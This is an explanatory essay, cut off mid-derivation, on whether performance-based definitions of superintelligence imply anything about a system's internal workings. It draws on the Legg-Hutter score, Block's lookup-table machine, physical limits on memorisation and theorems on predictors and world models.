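# Do performance-based definitions of superintelligence constrain how AI systems work inside?

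## What do performance-based definitions of superintelligence say, and what do they leave open?

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive domain, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion. Most people who use the word give it a performance-based definition: a system is superintelligent if it does well enough on enough tasks, regardless of what produces the performance.

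A performance-based definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how a system reasons, but it may still imply something about it. Perhaps no system could do so many things so well without keeping some picture of the world and comparing possible plans, in which case the definition implies a good deal about how the system works inside. Or perhaps systems with very different inner workings could produce the same results. Then anyone who pictures a superintelligence as an even smarter version of a brilliant person is assuming more than the definition states. The dispute is about internal architecture, meaning the algorithms, the representations (the forms in which a system holds information) and the division of labour by which a finished system produces its behaviour.

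### Good and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition doesn't specify how the machine works. Good argued separately that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both. He used a modified version of Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies (groups of neurons that fire together) to explain how a brain, and so perhaps a machine, could physically hold meaning and memory. These views were a forecast about engineering, and a machine built by quite different means would still have met his definition.

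In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This covers social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He explicitly left open whether it would be conscious and how it would be implemented, suggesting a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured cortical tissue. His *FAQ* (1998) added classical AI, which follows rules that programmers write, and neural networks, which learn from data. The definition in his 2014 book covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly all the fields that matter to people. Bostrom called this definition "noncommittal" about implementation. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote it as an example of treating superintelligence as "more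 of the same" human intelligence.

Unlike Good, Bostrom did not tie the engineering of superintelligence to the brain. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he judged that imitating the brain was the surer route in the end, since the brain is the one physical system already known to have general intelligence. But he thought some "unnatural or hybrid approach might well get there sooner".

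In 1998 he wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, although they can do things that no individual can. His reasons were that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Only the second reason is about performance, and the first seems slightly inconsistent with his willingness to count an ensemble of networked computers as a superintelligence.

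### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and condensed what these had in common into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's intelligence is then

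$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent's policy, which maps everything that has happened so far to the next action (or to probabilities over actions). Each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or puzzle, written as a rule for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the average total reward that an agent following $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter used this weighting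 to build in Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The score, $\Upsilon$, is the weighted sum of expected rewards over all environments. No program can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition, not a practical test.

The agent enters this formula only through the rewards that its actions earn. Legg and Hutter wrote that the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", and that $\pi$ could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Their own examples show how little inner sophistication counts. One agent keeps a table of what it has seen and done, with statistics on the reward that followed, and nine times out of ten picks the action with the best record. It outscores Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because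 it can pick up some regularity almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. (The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run.)

A toy example with two environments shows what the score does not measure. In both games the agent repeatedly chooses "up" or "down", and choice number $k$ can earn a reward of $2^{-k}$, so the first choice can earn a half, the second a quarter, and so on. The switching game, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's, rewards each choice that differs from the one before it. The up game rewards each choice of "up". Suppose the shortest program for the switching game is 4 bits long and the shortest for the up game is 3 bits long. These lengths are unrealistically short, but they keep the arithmetic easy.

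Now take two programs. The flipper looks at its own last choice and does the opposite, starting with "up". The counter ignores its past choices and counts rounds, answering "up" on odd rounds and "down" on even ones. Both produce up, down, up, down without end. In the switching game every choice from the second onward pays, so each program earns $\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac12$. In the up game the odd rounds pay, and each earns $\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{32} + \dots = \tfrac23$. Both therefore score

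$$2^{-4}\cdot\tfrac12 + 2^{-3}\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac{1}{32} + \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{11}{96} \approx 0.115$$

Adding environments or changing their weights would not separate the two programs, since they give the same answers in every environment. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg-Hutter score as one of a family of measures, each of which adds up expected rewards with its own set of non-negative weights. Every measure in the family gives equal totals to agents that earn equal rewards. To tell the programs apart, someone has to interfere with them. If both are forced to choose "down" in round three, the flipper chooses "up" in round four, while the counter chooses "down". The score does not reflect this difference because it depends only on histories that the agent produces without interference.

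Weights do affect how agents rank. An agent that always chooses "up" earns nothing in the switching game and 1 in the up game, for a score of 0.125, so it beats both of the alternating programs. A different reference machine might swap the two program lengths, and the alternating programs would then win by about 0.104 to 0.063. Legg and Hutter argued that complexity is nearly independent of the machine, since changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. That is reassuring for long descriptions but much less so for short ones, which a few bits can reorder. According to "What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?" (2025), a survey of the field, the right choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal.

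### Levels of AGI, and collectives that count as one system

Later definitions mostly dropped the mathematics and still did not specify how a system must work inside. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this neutrality an explicit principle. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The paper reviews nine earlier formulations and draws six principles from them, the first of which, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". The paper also grades performance. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the grades, a "Competent" general system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th, a "Virtuoso"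 system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans.

More recent work keeps this principle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) restates it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a work on policy that dismisses "AGI" as too vague to be useful, reserves "superintelligence" for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, is the most instructive recent case because it applies the principle to ten faculties with names that could describe a mind, such as attention, memory, reasoning and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Testers would score each faculty on tasks and compare the results with those of a sample of adults. Burnell and colleagues state explicitly that the taxonomy concerns what a system accomplishes, not how.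 They think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and that such systems will probably turn out to have processes that humans lack.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, sets the highest bar. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the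 problem.

Genewein and colleagues also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, much as a company today runs many copies of one language model. They set the bar at expert collectives partly to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins. Bostrom's definition excludes companies because it requires a superintelligence to be an intellect. Dropping that requirement makes the definition even less informative about how a system works inside. A million near-identical copies that share everything they learn could meet the bar, as could a market of very different specialists. Genewein and colleagues mention both as forms that a society of such systems might take.

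Even a definition based only on results depends on choices that its wording can hide. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Another choice is what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that proposals like universal intelligence are presented as purely technical when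 they partly depend on a judgement about which abilities are desirable. The toy games support this objection in one respect, because somebody has to choose the weights and that choice determines who wins.

### Definitions that look beyond results

Some critics think performance-based definitions are flawed because they are neutral about mechanism. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that they are "inherently empty of the architectural qualities that define genuine intelligence" and so give researchers no direction. The description is fair, but whether it is an objection depends on what the definition is for. Someone trying to build an intelligent machine needs guidance about mechanism, while someone worried about what a machine could do has good reason to count it as dangerous however it works.

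*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge its designers built in and the experience it has had. If two systems solve the same share of a set of unfamiliar puzzles, one after practising on a million similar puzzles and the other after seeing ten, their scores are equal. Chollet's measure would rate the second system as much more intelligent, provided that its designers did not build the solutions in.

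The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that only a performance-based definition would support it. He did the scoring alone and asks others to repeat it. Applying Chollet's standard requires knowing a system's history, meaning what was built into it and what it trained on, but two systems with the same history and skills could still work differently inside. Like Chollet's standard, the Legg-Hutter score penalises slow learners. In the up game, one of the toy games, half of the possible reward depends on the first choice.

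Pei Wang, another AI researcher, sorts definitions of AI by how they require a machine to resemble a human mind. The machine might have a similar structure, as a detailed model of the brain would, or behave like a person, as in Turing's imitation game. It might have the capability to solve problems that people need intelligence to solve. It might perform the same cognitive functions, such as perceiving, remembering and reasoning, or follow the same general principle. Wang prefers the last kind of definition, and his principle is adaptation by a system that never has enough knowledge or resources. Performance-based definitions of superintelligence are definitions by capability. A definition by structure would constrain internal architecture a great deal, and one by principle would constrain it somewhat, but under either, a system could outperform every human and still not qualify as superintelligent.

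### What counts as the inside

The vision scientist David Marr gave the standard way of separating what a system does from how it does it. Burnell and colleagues cite his 1982 book for this distinction. Marr described an information-processing system at three levels. The top level is the task it computes, such as adding two numbers. The middle level is the algorithm and the representation it operates on. For example, a system can add decimal digits column by column and carry, do the same in binary, or count upward from the larger number. The bottom level is the hardware, such as beads, transistors or neurons. The levels are fairly independent. The same procedure can run on an abacus or in a schoolchild's brain, and one computer can run all three addition algorithms.

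Performance-based definitions only partly fix the top level, because they require good results but no particular answer. Internal architecture lies mostly at the middle level, which concerns the algorithm. Bostrom's two lists of 1998 differ here, because digital computers and cortical tissue are alternatives in hardware, whereas classical AI and neural networks also differ in algorithm. He left both levels open. Specifying the network design doesn't settle the algorithm either. The transformer, the design used in most current language models, is fixed before training starts, but the algorithm a trained transformer runs depends on what it has learned.

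### Three ways in which results could constrain the inside

Legg and Hutter saw some connection between results and mechanism. They discussed a statement by 52 experts that defined intelligence through abilities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. A person without one of these abilities would cope with fewer environments, they remarked, so the abilities are implicit in their own definition too. They also wrote that intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and could equally be the effect of others that humans may not have. Both remarks can be true, but only if "implicit" means something weaker than logical consequence. It could mean at least three things, which the simple task of addition can illustrate.

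If a system can add any two twenty-digit numbers without error, we can deduce only a little about how it works inside. Changing any digit of either number changes the sum, so information about all forty digits must reach the output. This is true of every possible system that can do the task, however it was built. Claims about every possible system need a proof, and they apply only where the proof's assumptions hold.

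Limited memory and time rule out more. A list of ready-made answers would need $10^{40}$ entries, far beyond any existing computer, so a system that runs on real hardware has to exploit the regularity of addition somehow. The definitions differ in whether they impose such limits. The Legg-Hutter score sets no limit on computation, and the environment waits for as long as the agent takes to reply. Genewein and colleagues' definition includes a deadline, and Bostrom's point about real-time conversation comes close to setting one. A system that meets either standard has to compute its answers efficiently, which a high Legg-Hutter score does not by itself require.

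Machines and brains also face different limits. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that humans, who can think far more than they can say or take in, have to form deep, compressed models of the world and of one another to predict and communicate. Machines with much faster input and output might never need such models, or might form quite different abstractions. Training on human data seems to give large AI models some grasp of human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough. If Lawrence is right, brains and computers could develop different internal architectures to reach the same performance.

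Training also narrows the possibilities. Developers choose a neural network's design and use an automatic procedure to adjust a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs improve, so they do not write the network's algorithm themselves. Several compact methods of addition would fit in the same memory and finish in the same time. Which method or mixture of methods the network learns depends on the data, the network design and the adjustment procedure. Researchers cannot work this out from proofs about addition, so they have to examine trained networks, and their findings apply to systems made in roughly the same way. A superintelligence produced by a different kind of training, or grown in Bostrom's cultured cortical tissue, could add by some other method.

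## Could a system reach the required performance by looking up stored answers?

A lookup table stores a response for every possible input and computes nothing further. Such a table could give the same answers as the most capable reasoner imaginable without doing any reasoning, so anyone inferring a system's internal architecture from its results has to account for this possibility.

### Block's conversation machine

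The best-known lookup table in philosophy comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can behave intelligently. The usual standard was Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore gave his opponents a better definition that needs no judge, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

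Block then described a machine that meets this definition. If the conversation lasts an hour, the participants can type only a limited number of characters, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A huge team of programmers picks out the ones in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth.

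The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types because the programmers have already stored a sensible reply. It would pass any test of an hour or less, and with longer recordings it would pass a longer test of any fixed length. The same method could control a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation, because sense organs that register a finite number of distinct signals can receive only finitely many sequences of them in a finite time.

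Even so, Block judged that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compared it to a man who seems to be a genius because he is playing two chess grandmasters at once, but is only relaying each one's moves to the other. Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent without any programmers, if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

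Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. It is fairly weak, because it excludes at least one kind of processing but doesn't require any particular kind. He imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to have psychological mechanisms quite different from ours, and he thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He admitted that he could not say what the "richness" missing from his machine consists of. Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence, an objection that, if correct, would deprive psychologism of its main example.

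Block's argument mostly doesn't affect performance-based definitions of superintelligence, because they aren't meant to define thought or reason. A lookup table of superhuman engineering designs and persuasive speeches would meet them. The argument does count against inferring thought, planning or understanding from the wording of such a definition.

### What follows by logic alone

Block's construction works for any system that can receive only finitely many different inputs at each step, provided the test ends after a fixed number of steps. There are then only finitely many possible histories, so a table with one line for each history can reproduce the system's behaviour exactly. If the system makes random choices, each line holds the probabilities of the system's possible outputs. The table can even imitate learning. If someone explains the rules of a new game, the line for that history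 holds a good move in that game. Chollet's measure of intelligence would still penalise the table, because the table's designers built in every skill.

A long enough finite table can come arbitrarily close to any agent's Legg-Hutter score, provided that observations and rewards come from a finite list. No finite table can cover every interaction, because the score allows interactions that never end. But total reward is capped at 1, so the rewards still to come must eventually become negligible. In the toy games with "up" and "down", all the choices after the tenth can earn at most $\tfrac{1}{1024}$ between them, so an agent that uses a table for ten rounds and then always answers "up" would lose at most that much.

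Every function that a computer can calculate has infinitely many programs, if only because a programmer can always add a step that does nothing. The programs can also differ more substantially, by using unrelated methods or by storing the answers to a million common inputs and calculating the rest. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defines an intelligent machine by performance, much as Good did, and remarks that its intelligence must be inherent to its program, since without a program it would not act. That is true, but it implies only that the machine has a program, and we can't determine which one by logic alone.

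### Why no real system could be a complete table

Hector Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), examined a related thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined himself answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, without understanding a word. Levesque thought that the conclusion depended on the book and that nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, so he replaced Chinese with arithmetic.

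In his Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and after twenty steps the person reaches a page with the sum on it. Each number can take $10^{10}$ values, so the book needs

$$(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$$

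entries. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, which is generous, as the usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer $10^{80}$. On the usual estimate, each atom would have to hold $10^{120}$ sums. A partial table wouldn't help. Levesque thought that $10^{20}$ entries was about the limit of what anyone could build, and the chance that a table of that size contains a randomly chosen list is $10^{-180}$.

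Book B does the same job and is the size of a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, with instructions for adding column by column and carrying. Levesque's procedure uses the table three times for each of the 200 digits (ten columns of twenty), so the person makes 600 lookups. A programmer could write the procedure in a few lines of code.

Language creates the same difficulty much sooner. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 100 tokens (a short paragraph) is

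$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

Leaving out gibberish, which makes up most of these prompts, would still leave the table far too large to build. If only one prompt in $10^{300}$ made sense, the table would need $10^{170}$ entries. The largest table Levesque considers buildable could cover every prompt of four tokens. A table with one entry for every atom in the observable universe could cover every prompt of seventeen tokens.

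Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test a table could pass if it used all the storage that physics might conceivably allow. He estimated that speech carries at least 17 bits of information per second, from 200 words a minute at 5 bits a word. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If $N$ is the number of bits that a machine can store and $\beta$ is the number of bits per second in speech, the longest test it can pass is roughly

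$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{\beta}$$

Shieber supposed that a machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a region about $10^{-35}$ metres across, which he called a gross overestimate. A memory as large as the universe would then hold about $2^{610}$ bits, enough to store answers for 36.6 seconds of conversation. In a universe ten times older and a thousand times larger in volume, the limit would rise only to 37.2 seconds. Most of this memory would be useless, because signals from the distant parts would arrive after the test had ended. Allowing for the speed of light reduced the limit to about 27 seconds and made the age of the universe irrelevant. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre could store answers for 5.6 seconds.

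So a system that can converse sensibly for several minutes, whatever the judge says, is not a complete lookup table. Shieber argues in a shorter article for AI researchers that the Turing test can itself reveal whether a system meets the extra conditions its critics demand.

Size rules out a complete lookup table only if the test can draw on a vast range of inputs. A published exam with 500 questions needs a table of only 500 entries, so pure memorisation could produce a good score. Levesque made the same point about narrow conversations, noting that someone who only ever says "I love the Yankees!" may be indistinguishable from a fanatical baseball fan. The definitions of superintelligence cover a vast range of inputs because they require good results in nearly every domain. A complete table for superintelligence would therefore be too large, although one for a particular benchmark may not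 be.

### Computational complexity and the mental furniture

Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see truths beyond any computer following fixed formal rules. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) responds with a lookup table. It considers conversations of up to $10^{20}$ bits between two people, far more than anyone needs before concluding that the other is conscious. A table covering every such conversation would not fit into the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle produce the behaviour by looking up its replies. Anyone who claims that no computer could pass a test by conversation therefore has to argue that it would need too much time or memory.

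Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. If the amount needed grows as the square of the length, doubling the length multiplies it by four. If it grows exponentially, as it does for the table, every additional word multiplies it by a large factor. Aaronson compared the difference between these growth rates to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. He thought Penrose could coherently conjecture that every program able to pass would be as exponentially wasteful as the table, but he saw no compelling evidence for this and little hope of a proof.

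Some of Searle's critics drew a more ambitious conclusion from size, arguing that a compact, efficient program could converse well only if it contained representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning, and the other components of a mind. If they were right, we could infer a great deal about a system's internal architecture from its competence on real hardware. Aaronson found this reply "extremely interesting" but declined to endorse its implication that efficiency could make a program sentient. He also stressed how hard it is to prove that any program for a task like conversation needs more than a trivial amount of time or memory. Without such proofs, nobody can deduce what the most efficient conversational program would contain. The critics' list of components is a plausible guess based on people, the only good conversationalists they had seen.

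### Block's answer to the argument from size

Block anticipated the objection and made his own estimate. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. He also described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge speaks half of the sentences, this machine needs about $10^{750}$ replies, which is still far too many to store.

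His main answer was that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if the laws of physics forbid anyone to build it. He also speculated that in some part of the universe matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit inside a head. And he suggested that a mixture of a few stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as a bored, distracted human. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, by Drew McDermott (2014), rejects this last move: the table has to be exhaustive, and nobody may fall back on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. McDermott also rules out a table that sentient beings made by acting out responses to every input, which is close to what Block's programmers do. (Scott Garrabrant, an AI researcher, has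 pressed the related question of where such a table would come from.)

Daniel Dennett proposed counting sensible responses as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion in the resources it uses. Block replied that this concedes the argument, because the new definition puts a condition on internal processing. Block has a point, but a performance-based definition of superintelligence doesn't need Dennett's condition. Physics already excludes the complete table, and a deadline like the one Genewein and colleagues set, which an observer can check with only a clock, excludes slower brute-force methods.

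Block and his opponents can therefore both be right. Block's machine shows that superhuman performance does not by definition require reasoning. Levesque's and Shieber's calculations are about machines that could exist, and they are the ones that matter for predicting what an actual superintelligence would be like.

### How complicated a general predictor has to be

A real system has to be much smaller than a complete table. There is also a limit in the other direction, which Shane Legg proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. As with environments in the Legg-Hutter score, the complexity $K$ of a sequence is the length in bits of its shortest program. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops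 making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data. Even so, if a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then

$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on neither $n$ nor the predictor. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

The proof uses a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the digits so far. For example, if a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always repeats the last digit it saw, the sequence will be 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every guess will be wrong. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short routine for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is at most $c$ bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, this sequence must have complexity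 greater than $n$, because the predictor fails on it. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be more than $n - c$ bits.

Legg pointed out that the result also applies to agents that act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring them. He also described a predictor that comes close to the minimum length but contains hardly any knowledge in the ordinary sense, so the result does not show that a superintelligence must contain a vast amount of knowledge. Almost all of the predictor's length is taken up by a single number, $h$, which is how many of the programs up to $n$ bits long print digits for ever. The predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have printed enough digits, then copies the next digit from one that agrees with the data so far. A huge library of specialised methods could also satisfy the theorem, because the theorem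 constrains only the length of the program.

A further weakness of the theorem is that the sequences that require a complex predictor take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the first $n$ digits in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. That includes any sequence that a practical computer could keep producing. This predictor is far too slow to use, because it tries every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. On the hundredth digit, it would try more than $10^{30}$ programs for more than $10^{30}$ steps each. The theorem therefore does not show that a real system must be complex to learn the patterns it is likely to meet. The pressure to store useful knowledge comes from having to answer quickly after seeing limited data. Legg acknowledged that restricting the resources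 of both the predictor and the source of the sequence would make the problem much harder to analyse.

### Many compressed programs remain

A system that performs well across nearly every domain on real hardware must therefore compress what it knows and generalise, which means responding well to inputs that have no stored response. But it could use different regularities from the ones people use, or the same ones in a different form.

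Levesque's examples show how much freedom this leaves. Book D adds two columns at a time with a hundred-by-hundred table, which takes more memory but fewer steps than Book B. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Levesque counted them all as ways of adding. He also counted different methods of multiplying as multiplication. The school method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, while a method discovered in 1962 takes on the order of $n^{\log_2 3}$, or about $n^{1.58}$. For thousand-digit numbers, that is roughly a million steps against 57,000, ignoring constant factors. Levesque called both methods multiplication because he wanted to know whether someone could produce the right answers without really multiplying. Someone interested in internal architecture has to distinguish them, even though they always give the same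 answers.

Block used three more imaginary machines to make a similar point about conversation. Each predicts what a certain person would say and then says it. One calculates the paths of all the elementary particles in the person's body, another calculates the changing states of the person's neurons, and the third applies a complete psychological theory to a description of the person's mind. None of them stores conversations, and each could carry on for years by repeatedly solving the same equations, so a longer conversation need not require vastly more resources. Block suspected that none of these machines would be intelligent, though he conceded that he had not fully argued for this and that the particle machine might be physically impossible. If they worked, all three would give the same replies, although one would represent particles, another neurons and the third beliefs.

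Two superintelligences would not have to give the same answers. They could use different methods to design different bridges, both better than any human engineer's. We would need further premises to conclude that both must contain something as specific as a model of the world, such as the wide range of goals assumed in a recent theorem about capable agents.

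## Does success at many different goals require a model of the world?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that a machine can behave intelligently without an internal model of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues summarise his view in *General agents contain world models* (2025) as holding that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can produce all intelligent behaviour by continually sensing and acting. For example, a robot that turns away whenever it detects a wall can cross a cluttered room without storing a map, because it can check where the walls are when it needs to.

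If Brooks was right about all intelligent behaviour, a system could meet a performance-based definition of superintelligence without a world model, which is information that can be used to predict what follows from an action in a given state. In a theorem mostly about long-term goals, Richens and colleagues set out to prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of such goals must have a world model. They assume nothing about the agent's design or training, so the theorem would cover any superintelligence that meets its conditions.

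### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to settle the question. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that controls something else, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Taken literally, the title implies that a competent agent must represent whatever it controls.

Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model of the environment, with the response to each state standing for that state.

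But the fixed response can be the same for every state. Suppose a controller has to keep a deep cellar at a constant temperature and can detect whether it is sunny or raining outside. If the weather never affects the cellar, the controller should leave the heater off either way. Its policy is deterministic, so it would count as a model of the weather, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens and colleagues therefore don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. They wanted to show that a capable agent contains enough information to predict how its environment will behave.

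### How either-or goals reveal what an agent knows

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one given state to another, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state the environment is in.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its depth, $n$. A goal can also allow alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that has to either carry out a fixed series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

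The agent's policy is deterministic and depends on both its goal and what has happened so far. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

To see how such an agent's choices reveal probabilities, imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. We want to find out this figure by watching the robot. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

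- it starts by pushing, and the door then opens on at most $k$ of ten attempts;
- it starts by waving, and the door then opens on more than $k$ of ten attempts.

After the first action, the robot only has to keep returning to the door and pushing it. It can't influence how often the door opens, so only its first decision matters, and that depends on which total is more likely.

The chance of at most two openings in ten attempts is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect robot will therefore wave when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2 and push when $k$ is 3 or more. It switches at three out of ten, which gives us an estimate of 0.3 without looking inside the robot or letting it finish the task.

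A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.1, it must still switch at three. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely total when the two chances are fairly close, so it might switch at two, three or four, and our estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts make the estimate more precise, because the share of successes in a long series is usually close to the true probability.

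### The bound on the error

Let $P$ be the probability we want to know, $N$ the number of attempts and $k^*$ the value of $k$ at which the agent switches. Richens and colleagues show that the chance of at least $k^*$ successes and the chance of at most $k^*$ successes must both be at least

$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

For a perfect agent this is one half, so $k^*$ is the median number of successes. For an imperfect agent, a standard result called Chebyshev's inequality limits how far $k^*$ can be from the average, $NP$. The distance is at most

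$$\sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}$$

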